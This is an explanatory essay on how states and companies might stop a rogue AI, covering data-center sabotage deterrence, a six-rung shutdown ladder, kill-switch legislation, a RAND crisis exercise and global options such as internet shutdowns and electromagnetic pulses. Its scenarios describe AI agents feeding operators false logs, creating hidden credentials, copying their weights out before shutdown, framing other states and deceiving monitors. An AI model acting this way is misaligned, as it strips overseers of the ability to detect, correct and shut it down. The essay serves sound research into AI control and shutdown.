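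Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country tried to build a superintelligence, rival states would have a motive to wreck the project. If the country kept control of the superintelligence, it might be able to disarm everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals could begin with spying and go on to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider corrupt a training run. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and physical strikes on data centers are near the top of the scale. A government that expects this response has less to gain from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out the steps of escalation, build large data centers far from cities and accept inspections.

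Force is more likely to work during training because copies matter less then. The owners of a half-trained model can back it up anywhere, but they need another enormous cluster to finish it. A strike on the training site could therefore delay a project by months or years even if every file survived.

Deterrence also depends on how a government's leaders judge the risks and rewards. Suppose they value finishing the project at V, expect to lose L if an attack succeeds, and put the chance of a successful attack at s. The expected value of racing is (1 − s)V − sL, so the government will hold back only if s is greater than V / (V + L). That means s must exceed 50% if the prize and the loss seem equally large, and 90% if the prize seems nine times as large. For an attack to succeed, rivals must notice the project in time, be willing to strike, and carry out the strike successfully. If each of these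 is 80% likely given the ones before it, s is only 51%.

Critics doubt every factor in that product. One worry is that states will hide or harden their data centers, and the Gulf offers some early evidence of this. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carries a Reuters report that officials now expect to spread most of the campus over several sites. They are considering building some facilities underground and putting the most sensitive ones inside mountains, and they are adding interceptors and jamming equipment to the design. These changes became known only six months after the first strikes.

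*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates this move and argues that burying a giant data center would take several times as long as building an ordinary one and cost far more. Cooling it and replacing its chips would be difficult, rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still attack it afterward. The UAE's experience does not yet show whether this is right, because Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the project's cost or schedule, and the first phase is going ahead at the original site with some added protection.

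Hiding a large data center looks harder than protecting it against attack. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the campus and included a map of its location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time, but two of Reuters' sources confirmed that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base. A capable intelligence service will probably notice a cluster that needs gigawatts of power and thousands of builders, but it might miss a small research team with a better training method.

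The lack of a clear red line may be a more serious problem. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, made this criticism in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and no rival can be sure which training run is the dangerous one. A state might strike too early and start a needless war, or wait too long. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Cold War deterrence also worked with vague lines, and that states could object to AI systems that carry out AI research with little human involvement. That is a reasonable line, but laboratories hand research over to AI gradually, so rivals could argue for months about whether anyone had crossed it.

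Many military analysts worry about escalation, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, who responded to the proposal soon after it appeared. An attack on a data center inside a nuclear-armed country could lead to a much larger war. Iran's strikes provide little evidence about this risk, because Iran was already at war and the buildings stood in two small states without nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home soil, where only the most aggressive kind of attack could reach them. Hendrycks and the other supporters of MAIM answer that states would start with less severe measures, such as deniable sabotage that kills nobody, and that remote sites would limit the deaths if states did use missiles. They also think that a state facing permanent domination by a rival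 would accept serious risks to prevent it.

The Gulf war was a small test of threats against data centers, and they appear not to have deterred Iran's enemies. By its own account, the Guard warned that it would attack technology companies if there were more assassinations, and it attacked when the assassinations continued. The United States still bombed the nuclear plant in July. But Iran was threatening to punish its enemies by destroying something they could do without. Under MAIM, the attacker's aim would be to destroy the data center itself, so a strike could succeed even after the threat had failed.

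Several of the people most afraid of AI want this kind of force available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should agree to shut down large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, repeats the case for an enforced treaty. They don't believe that bombs would stop a superintelligence once it existed, so they want governments to act before anyone can build one. Their treaty would put even small clusters of advanced chips under international monitoring, so inspectors would know where the chips were long before anyone had to decide whether to attack them.

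## Cutting the power to a rogue AI in the United States

American officials who wanted to black out a data center in Virginia would have to deal with its owner, its tenants, a utility and probably a judge, whereas Iran needed nobody's consent to attack Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that if the United States decided tomorrow that it had to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Jeff Colgan directs Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, which studies the politics of energy.

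The study covers a deliberately narrow case, in which a moderately capable AI runs on hardware that somebody could identify and cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. It considers only American law and the American sites where companies serve leading models, which are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites where models are trained. It leaves out human misuse of AI and ordinary breakdowns, because in both cases a government can order an owner to act.

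Colgan and colleagues concede that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. They write that pulling the plug would probably fail against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. So most of their assumptions favor the people trying to cut the power, which makes the negative answer more convincing.

### Six rungs from monitoring to the grid

The Brown report arranges the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

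| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the AI from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
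| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised; a court order could overcome this but takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the data center's landlord | Officials must reach many private companies and block every path, using legal powers that are ill-suited, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

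OpenAI's agents got past the first two rungs in the summer of 2026, but the third worked because OpenAI owned the machines.

Officials would need the sixth rung only if the earlier ones had failed. According to Colgan and colleagues, the developer might be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The AI might also have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring tools against the developer, or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable AI could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so the report does not treat the failure of every earlier rung as an unlikely coincidence.

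### An agent on leased servers

Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model whose weights are not public. The firm trains the model further for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many companies keep their servers. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware, so the third rung is missing from the start.

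Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access, and the second rung fails too. It begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

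The agent in this story doesn't need robots, factories or superhuman intelligence. The firm and the data center operator also have innocent reasons to hesitate, because the firm sees clean logs and the operator sees a tenant who pays on time.

The story assumes that hundreds of victims, some with their own security teams, fail for weeks to trace the break-ins to one building. This assumption may favor the agent too much, but it has some support: Hugging Face shut out its attackers without knowing whose model they were.

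Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is failure to find the hardware, and the others include on-site backup power and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also judge that locating an AI can be hard. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they consider it fairly simple, technically, to shut down an AI confined to data centers. They think investigators might trace the AI through its internet address, but that finding it could also be very difficult or effectively impossible.

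### Who may order the power off

American electricity law has no ready procedure for cutting power to a rogue AI. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the law did not foresee an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer, or that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

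Federal emergency powers over electricity mostly serve to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and companies to deliver electricity during an emergency. Since 2015, the secretary has also had the power to order measures that protect the grid from hackers, once the president declares a grid security emergency. An AI that attacked utilities might qualify as such an emergency, but one that only robbed hospitals probably wouldn't.

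Grid operators cut off customers during severe shortages to keep the rest of the system from collapsing, so the switches exist and crews know how to use them. But officials lack clear authority to disconnect a customer for what its computers are doing.

Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies refuse to act, the realistic option is to go through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak backup at best. Federal judges can act quickly because they can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side and approve a search warrant by telephone. In 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers before telling the owners.

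However, those tools exist for cases against people. American hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally breaks into a computer, and no court has settled how it applies when an agent acts on nobody's instructions. Prosecutors would also need evidence. In the Brown example, the firm could in good faith produce logs showing that its agent had done nothing, and a careful judge might want a witness to explain why the logs were false.

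### Why the servers stay on

Data center operators treat the loss of grid power as a routine fault. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running on backup power after their grid connection failed.

A government that disconnected several large data centers at once would have to prepare for a sudden surplus of power, which can destabilize a grid just as a shortage can. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes such a surplus in Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. A transmission line failed there in July 2024 and the voltage dipped, so dozens of data centers automatically switched to their own batteries and generators. Grid operators suddenly had 1.5 gigawatts more power than customers were using.

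In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, in the middle of the same cluster. The data centers it supplied ran on backup power for several days, according to the state's environmental regulator, which Gottlieb cites. An AI running in those data centers would have had that long to respond after losing grid power.

Some new sites will have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt, gas-powered, off-grid data center that Amazon is developing in West Texas, and another of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft and Chevron are developing 30 miles away. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion of a SpaceXAI site.

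These sites may be easier to black out in one respect, because large gas turbines usually depend on a pipeline and stop soon after somebody closes the valve, while diesel generators have fuel stored beside them. Officials would then need authority over a gas supplier instead of an electric utility.

Backup power is a much smaller problem for people inside the building. They can switch off the generators as well as the grid supply, and many server rooms have an emergency button that cuts both. Police outside can turn back the fuel trucks. Armed police can therefore shut off backup power, as long as they know which building to enter and have a warrant or an order that lets them in.

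### A thirteen-minute copy

A slow shutdown could give an AI time to copy itself elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte, ten times the size of the model in the earlier examples. Sending it over the same 10-gigabit link takes a little over 13 minutes.

No American court has issued an order against a rogue AI, so there is no record of how long one would take. Suppose prosecutors worked extremely fast and delivered a signed order to the data center's staff six hours after the first alarm. By then, the agent could have sent 27 copies of the file over the link. If officials then cut only the grid connection, and the generators had fuel for one day, the agent would have time to send another 108. Heatmap also warns that a court order might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

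But the 13 minutes cover only the transfer, and the copy also needs suitable chips to run on. One server with eight AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold the whole terabyte and run a single copy. An ordinary computer would have to keep the weights on a drive. If the model used every weight for each token and the drive could read 5 gigabytes per second, each token would take 200 seconds, so the computer would produce 18 tokens an hour. Many current models use only a small share of their weights for each token and would run faster, though probably still too slowly to keep ahead of human defenders.

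The agent would therefore have to rent, hack or borrow a proper AI server. Barnett and colleagues suggest making this harder by having cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job sites verify customers' identities. The agent in the Brown example might pass such a check, at least with some suppliers, because it operates under a real company's verified account.

The transfer also has to escape notice. A terabyte leaving at full speed could stand out, although many companies send backups of that size. An agent using only 1% of the link would need about 22 hours, and one using 0.1% would need a little over nine days. Both times are well within the several weeks that the agent in the example goes undetected.

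A firm limit on outgoing data would be more effective. If the machines that store the weights could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days. The machines could still send roughly 2.5 billion tokens of text a day, enough for many businesses. However, somebody would have to enforce the limit on equipment the agent could not control, such as the data center's own routers.

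An agent built on an open-weight model faces fewer of these obstacles because other companies already have the model's weights. The agent needs to send only its notes and instructions, and 100 megabytes of those would cross the same link in less than a tenth of a second.

Given these numbers, it is better to cut the cables before the power, because an agent without a network connection can't copy itself elsewhere while the generators run. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since somebody only has to unplug a cable. People at the site could do this without contacting every carrier on the fifth rung, though they would have to find every cable and any wireless link. Vermeer considers doing this on a global scale almost impossible.

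Only an automatic system is likely to react within 13 minutes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI overhauled its response system and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. An automatic system would remove the judge and the telephone calls from the process, but it would work only on machines whose owners had installed it, and the agent would have a strong reason to deceive the monitor.

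### What an emergency would repair

Colgan and colleagues think people might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency, and they do not base their argument on that case. A defender of the objection that armed humans can always pull the plug could reply that such an emergency is the only case that matters, since lesser harms, such as an AI sending false invoices, can be stopped without an army.

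American history partly supports that reply. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, although no statute authorized it. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2, eight weeks after the seizure. A blackout would need to last only hours or days, so a president who acted before the legal question was settled could probably cut power to a data center long before the courts had finished.

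An emergency would therefore do much to meet the third condition, that someone with authority makes the decision. It would also make greater losses bearable, which is half of the sixth condition. Utility crews and technicians might be more willing to obey if they felt in danger themselves. Soldiers' obedience raises separate questions of duty.

The second condition would remain a problem, because officials with a presidential order still would not know which servers an AI is using. An emergency cannot fix the first condition either, because legal obstacles disappear only after the people in charge agree that there is an emergency, and an AI that hides well can delay that agreement. Until then, officials stay in the middle range that the Brown report describes, where the law still binds them. By the time the emergency is obvious, the AI has had more time to copy itself, which makes the speed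 half of the sixth condition harder to meet.

The fourth condition could also get worse, because an AI capable of causing a national emergency might have disrupted the telephone network or learned to forge official orders. People also can't overcome some organizational obstacles just by ignoring rules. If a utility has no list of which lines feed which data centers, and no way to check that a caller represents the government, its crews cannot make up for that in an afternoon.

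### Switches at every layer

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible switches at each layer of the technology, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Every layer offers narrow and broad options, so the choice is less simple than in the Brown ladder, which ends with electricity as the bluntest tool. A network operator can block one internet address or break the connections among many, and a data center operator can disconnect a single chip or the entire site.

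Each layer also has an "intervention owner", Feldgoise and colleagues' term for whoever has technical control of the switch, who may be neither the AI's developer nor its user. The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider might only have to close an account or block an address. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad cuts, coordinated among different companies.

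Before anyone gives an order, somebody has to work out where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who owns the relevant switch, and how to reach them. Colgan and colleagues raise many of the same difficulties. Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how people will check that the shutdown worked. If the attacks stop when a data center loses power, the agent may be gone, or a copy elsewhere may have paused them.

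Refineries and chemical plants have for decades had emergency systems that shut down a process when conditions become hazardous. These systems give some reason to think a shutdown switch for AI could work, but it would be harder to know when to use it. Refineries have pressure and temperature gauges with agreed danger levels, while nobody has an equally reliable way to tell whether an AI has gone rogue.

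In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposes chips that stop working unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute. Jamming communications would shut the chips down, so an AI would have to forge the message to keep running. But a network fault, or an enemy who blocked the message, could stop every chip that was working properly.

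In 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technological hurdle to controls at the data center level, including kill switches for chips. Controls built into the chips themselves are some way off. Barnett and colleagues put these in their lowest category, for measures that lack working prototypes or whose designers have not yet settled important details.

### Kill-switch proposals in Washington, California and London

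The most prominent American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House in July 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

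According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. When an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

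In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The firm in the Brown example might also fall outside the bill, since a mid-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one agent. The developer of the underlying model might earn that much, but it cannot stop the firm's agent.

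Colgan and colleagues' broader criticism is that current policy proposals settle who should decide to stop an AI but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act goes slightly further, because it would make companies keep a working switch. A heavy fine could also persuade an unwilling company to comply, but it would not help a company whose AI had locked it out.

Supporters of a kill switch argue that AI companies are moving faster than their ability to control what they build. An article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website says that companies could keep innovating but would have to answer to their users. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, describes the switch as more a set of procedures than a physical device. ControlAI complains that an engineer who sees a model going rogue has nothing like the emergency button on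 a factory floor.

Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. He told Hall that a shutdown costs a company money and may help its competitors. Giving the government the power to order a shutdown is a reasonable answer to that problem, though officials would still depend largely on the company to tell them what had happened.

Opponents of a kill switch fear that the switch itself would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its servers to lock out its operators. A software switch might well fail then, which is a reason to keep a physical one. A mandatory switch could also become a target. If hospitals and airports came to depend on an AI system, anyone who stole the means of shutting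 it down could cause great harm. Narrow switches that someone must operate on site would reduce this danger but be slower.

Other proposals are at least as unsettled. Feldgoise and colleagues point to a Senate bill, a separate House bill from Representative Thomas Kean, and an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on September 18 to advance the creation of a kill switch.

California's freedom to regulate AI depends partly on the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill on advanced AI. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, later proposed keeping state laws that protect people more strongly than the federal law, but had not published a revised text by late November. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

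*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Its title refers to the argument that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligences made in the United States. This is a fair objection to a law that binds only British developers, but a weaker one to a power to disconnect data centers in Britain. American models can run in Britain too, and the Department of Homeland Security has no authority to send anyone to a data center there.

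## An AI already spread worldwide

The Brown University study of American shutdown powers excluded AIs that spread faster than officials can act. Once an AI is running in dozens of countries, people need a measure that reaches all the copies, or enough of them to matter. RAND, an American research organization with long ties to the military, published two studies of this situation in 2025, one reporting on a crisis exercise and the other examining technical measures with global reach.

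### Twenty-six deaths and no culprit

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers, with a RAND facilitator as the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had served at the highest level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs. The third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and the fourth had only current or former officials.

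In the first turn, the players learn that somebody has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president even though the intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

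### Three suspects and three incompatible plans

In all four runs, the players first wanted to find out who had carried out the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China very quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. It would be hard for a government to mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation.

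A wrong guess could therefore prevent the right response, and an intelligent attacker might try to mislead investigators into making one. Suppose investigators think that China and a rogue AI are equally likely culprits, and then find comments in Chinese in the attackers' code. If 60% of Chinese attacks would contain such comments but only 20% of attacks by an AI would, the chance that China is responsible rises from 50% to 75%. If the AI always plants them, finding them should instead lower that chance from 50% to 38%. Investigators who don't know whether the AI is trying to frame China can't tell whether the comments make China more or less likely to be responsible.

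Attribution was slow in the real incidents of 2026, even though nobody is known to have planted false clues. In the Hugging Face case, it had to come from OpenAI, which had the agents' records. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report of at least four more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The public learned of the attempted breach of the government site in late September, about four months after it happened.

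The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They named stronger defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, plans to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles, and the isolation of data centers that the attacker might have compromised. This supports the objection, because people could start disconnecting data centers before they had identified the attacker, although the players did not know which ones to disconnect.

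### No list of what to unplug

In every run, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the United States could do it. They didn't know which computer-controlled machines were in use around the country, which of those were vulnerable, or how to switch off some without switching off all of them. Lacking a better list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors. These include energy, food, health care, finance and transportation, so unplugging everything in them would shut down most of the economy.

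A more selective shutdown would need help from the companies that make, sell and operate the machines, including foreign ones, since many robots come from abroad. Several players suggested building physical switches into the machines in case an AI had taken over the software. Two groups discussed how to put such switches into so many networked products, and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

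The players said they would lean toward aggressive measures, including disruptive ones, if they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming. But they also had no estimate of the harm those measures would do.

Two groups considered a role for ordinary citizens. Some players thought the danger might justify something like civil defense, with civilians destroying machines that could hurt people. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group reached agreement. Civilians could smash a delivery robot, but they couldn't tell which computers on their street held a copy of the AI.

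In the second turn, all the groups wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. They wanted the government to set up a back channel with China before any crisis, and to prepare a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They said nobody in the government had yet done the thinking such a plan would require.

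### What the script settled in advance

RAND had written both turns beforehand, so the players' recommendations in the first turn could not stop the agents from spreading before the second. When players called an effective response nearly impossible, they were reacting to a scenario where the AI had already won the race described in the last of the six conditions. The exercise is not evidence that an AI would win that race. It also doesn't show whether any shutdown would have worked, because the players only discussed and recommended measures.

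An exercise like this is better at showing what experienced people would ask for and find missing. Four groups with different members asked for much the same things, so the gaps are less likely to reflect one group's ignorance. Still, a real cabinet secretary could call an agency and get an answer that a player in a two-hour game could not. The Brown researchers had far more time and a much easier case, but they did not find a workable procedure either.

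The script was also generous to the AI for its date, late 2025 or early 2026. METR, which tests what AI models can do, studied the agents working inside four leading AI companies in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents could plausibly have started a small group of copies that ran without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

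The record of past cyber operations is another reason to treat the scripted attack as an extreme case. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategists' expectations. Sulmeyer also expects AI to change the conditions that have limited them, some more than others.

### Nuclear explosions in space

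*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures in detail, including the players' idea of an electromagnetic pulse. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a global cutoff almost impossible, also worked on the exercise. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" for stopping a rogue AI.

In his paper, Vermeer assumes the AI is spreading around the world, can survive without human technicians, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He leaves out cutting the power to individual data centers, although he thinks local measures are probably critical to an overall strategy. He also leaves out missile strikes on power plants and computing sites, because they would be hard to extend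 to the whole world.

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the atmosphere sends an electromagnetic pulse toward the ground, where it creates sudden voltages in wires. The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, so a wire one centimeter long could pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronic parts. A bigger bomb would raise the peak only slightly, because the field levels off at about that strength.

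A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field to about a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same wire. Many large computing sites may offer similar protection. Long cables collect more energy than short ones, so the power grid could suffer worse damage than the servers. A spare drive in a drawer, with no power and no cable attached, would be one of the hardest things to destroy. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

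One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, an area the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. There would also have to be a delay between explosions to let the atmosphere recover.

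The harm to people would be enormous. They would lose electricity, telephones and computers while they still needed them to fight what was left of the AI. If the AI had shielded machines or stored backups, it might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers would see American warheads in flight and could easily conclude that a nuclear war had begun.

Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that a worldwide pulse is extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions for success. If people know which sites the AI is using, he thinks they would do better to cut the power to those sites or that region. So a pulse would be worth considering only if people had not located the machines, and then they would have to target almost everything.

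### Turning off the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its existing copies. The internet has no central switch, and its designers built it to route around damage. Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it, which people could combine.

| Method | What a government would have to control | What the AI could still use |
|---|---|---|
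| Make the big networks stop telling one another which addresses they can reach | Nearly all the companies that run the internet's backbone, most of them probably outside the United States | Smaller and private networks, through which a capable AI might set up its own routes |
| Shut down the directory that turns website names into numeric addresses | The 12 organizations that run the directory's 13 root servers | Stored copies of the directory, and the numeric addresses themselves |
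| Disconnect the exchanges where networks meet, and the undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchanges and some 600 cables, including planned ones | Private fiber, satellites and connections within countries |

The directory may be the easiest target. Nine of the 12 organizations have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If they shut it down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored answers had expired. But this would hurt people more than the AI, because a program can store the long numbers that people can't remember without names.

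Disconnecting the cables would be harder for an AI to get around, but Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet fast enough to matter. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Disabling only the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and certain groups of undersea cables looks more practical, and would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. A government could much more easily shut down the internet only within its own borders, since it can give orders to the carriers there.

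A partial cut would slow down copying far more than coordination. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link, but would take about 22 hours over a 100-megabit satellite connection. That same satellite connection could still send 100 megabytes of notes and instructions in eight seconds, and a short message almost at once, so copies that were already running could keep working together.

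Gaining this delay would do serious harm, because banks, traffic systems, factories, emergency services and armed forces all use the internet, and few have prepared to do without it. Vermeer concludes that attacks on routing or on the directory might be feasible, at least for a time, if the AI could not find a way around them, but he thinks it probably could. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organize that work without the internet.

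### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer considers specialized AI more likely to work than the other measures, although he calls it highly speculative. He describes two versions. One, based on an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin," programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI has less to run on. The other is a hunter-killer AI, which would search infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them.

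Both the hunter and the vermin would have to break into computers as skillfully as the rogue AI and adapt when it fought back, so they would be dangerous too. People would want to restrict a hunter to keep it under control, but the restrictions might cause it to lose to an unrestricted opponent. They would want an off switch in the vermin, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Either would probably do much less collateral harm than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, unless people also lost control of the hunter.

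The hunter would have one large advantage because its owners could give it entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines and keep breaking through their defenses.

A hunter does not have to work perfectly. Suppose a million copies of the rogue AI are running, and each makes an average of 1.5 new copies before a hunter deletes it. The number of copies then grows by half in every generation. If a partial network cut blocks half of the copying, each copy makes an average of only 0.75 new ones, and after about 48 generations a single copy is left. A network cut that could never stop the AI by itself might therefore let the hunters win. A real AI would change its methods as its numbers fell, so the decline would probably be less steady.

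Vermeer suggests using hunting software first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and a nuclear pulse as the last resort. The hunting software comes first because it travels over the same networks as its target. Once the network was down, technicians would have to carry it from site to site on drives.

Overall, Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He therefore puts more weight on prevention, and on agreements made in advance that would let many countries act locally at the same time. The second recommendation leaves some room for the objection, because Vermeer shows that the U.S. government probably can't shut down such an AI everywhere by itself, but he did not study what a hundred governments could do if each sent people to the data centers on its own territory.

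### Contained but still alive

Vermeer's distinction between containing an AI and eradicating it is central to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026). Ross Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, reviewed Vermeer's paper, so his similar view is not independent confirmation.

Gruetzemacher uses "containment" to mean taking away an AI's ability to spread and act freely, though the AI may survive. People would do this by cutting off the data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity it depends on. The next step, which he calls threat neutralization, removes the danger itself. If people turn everything back on before finishing that step, they are roughly where they were before containment.

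Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. The mildest are limited to a single data center and include most of the shutdowns discussed so far. The middle class includes closing cloud regions and breaking up networks. In the most severe class, governments shut down electricity and production on a large scale, which would probably interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He considers a measure justified when the AI would do about as much harm as the measure itself. Officials would need extremely high confidence that the threat was real before using the most severe class, and he admits that they may not get it quickly.

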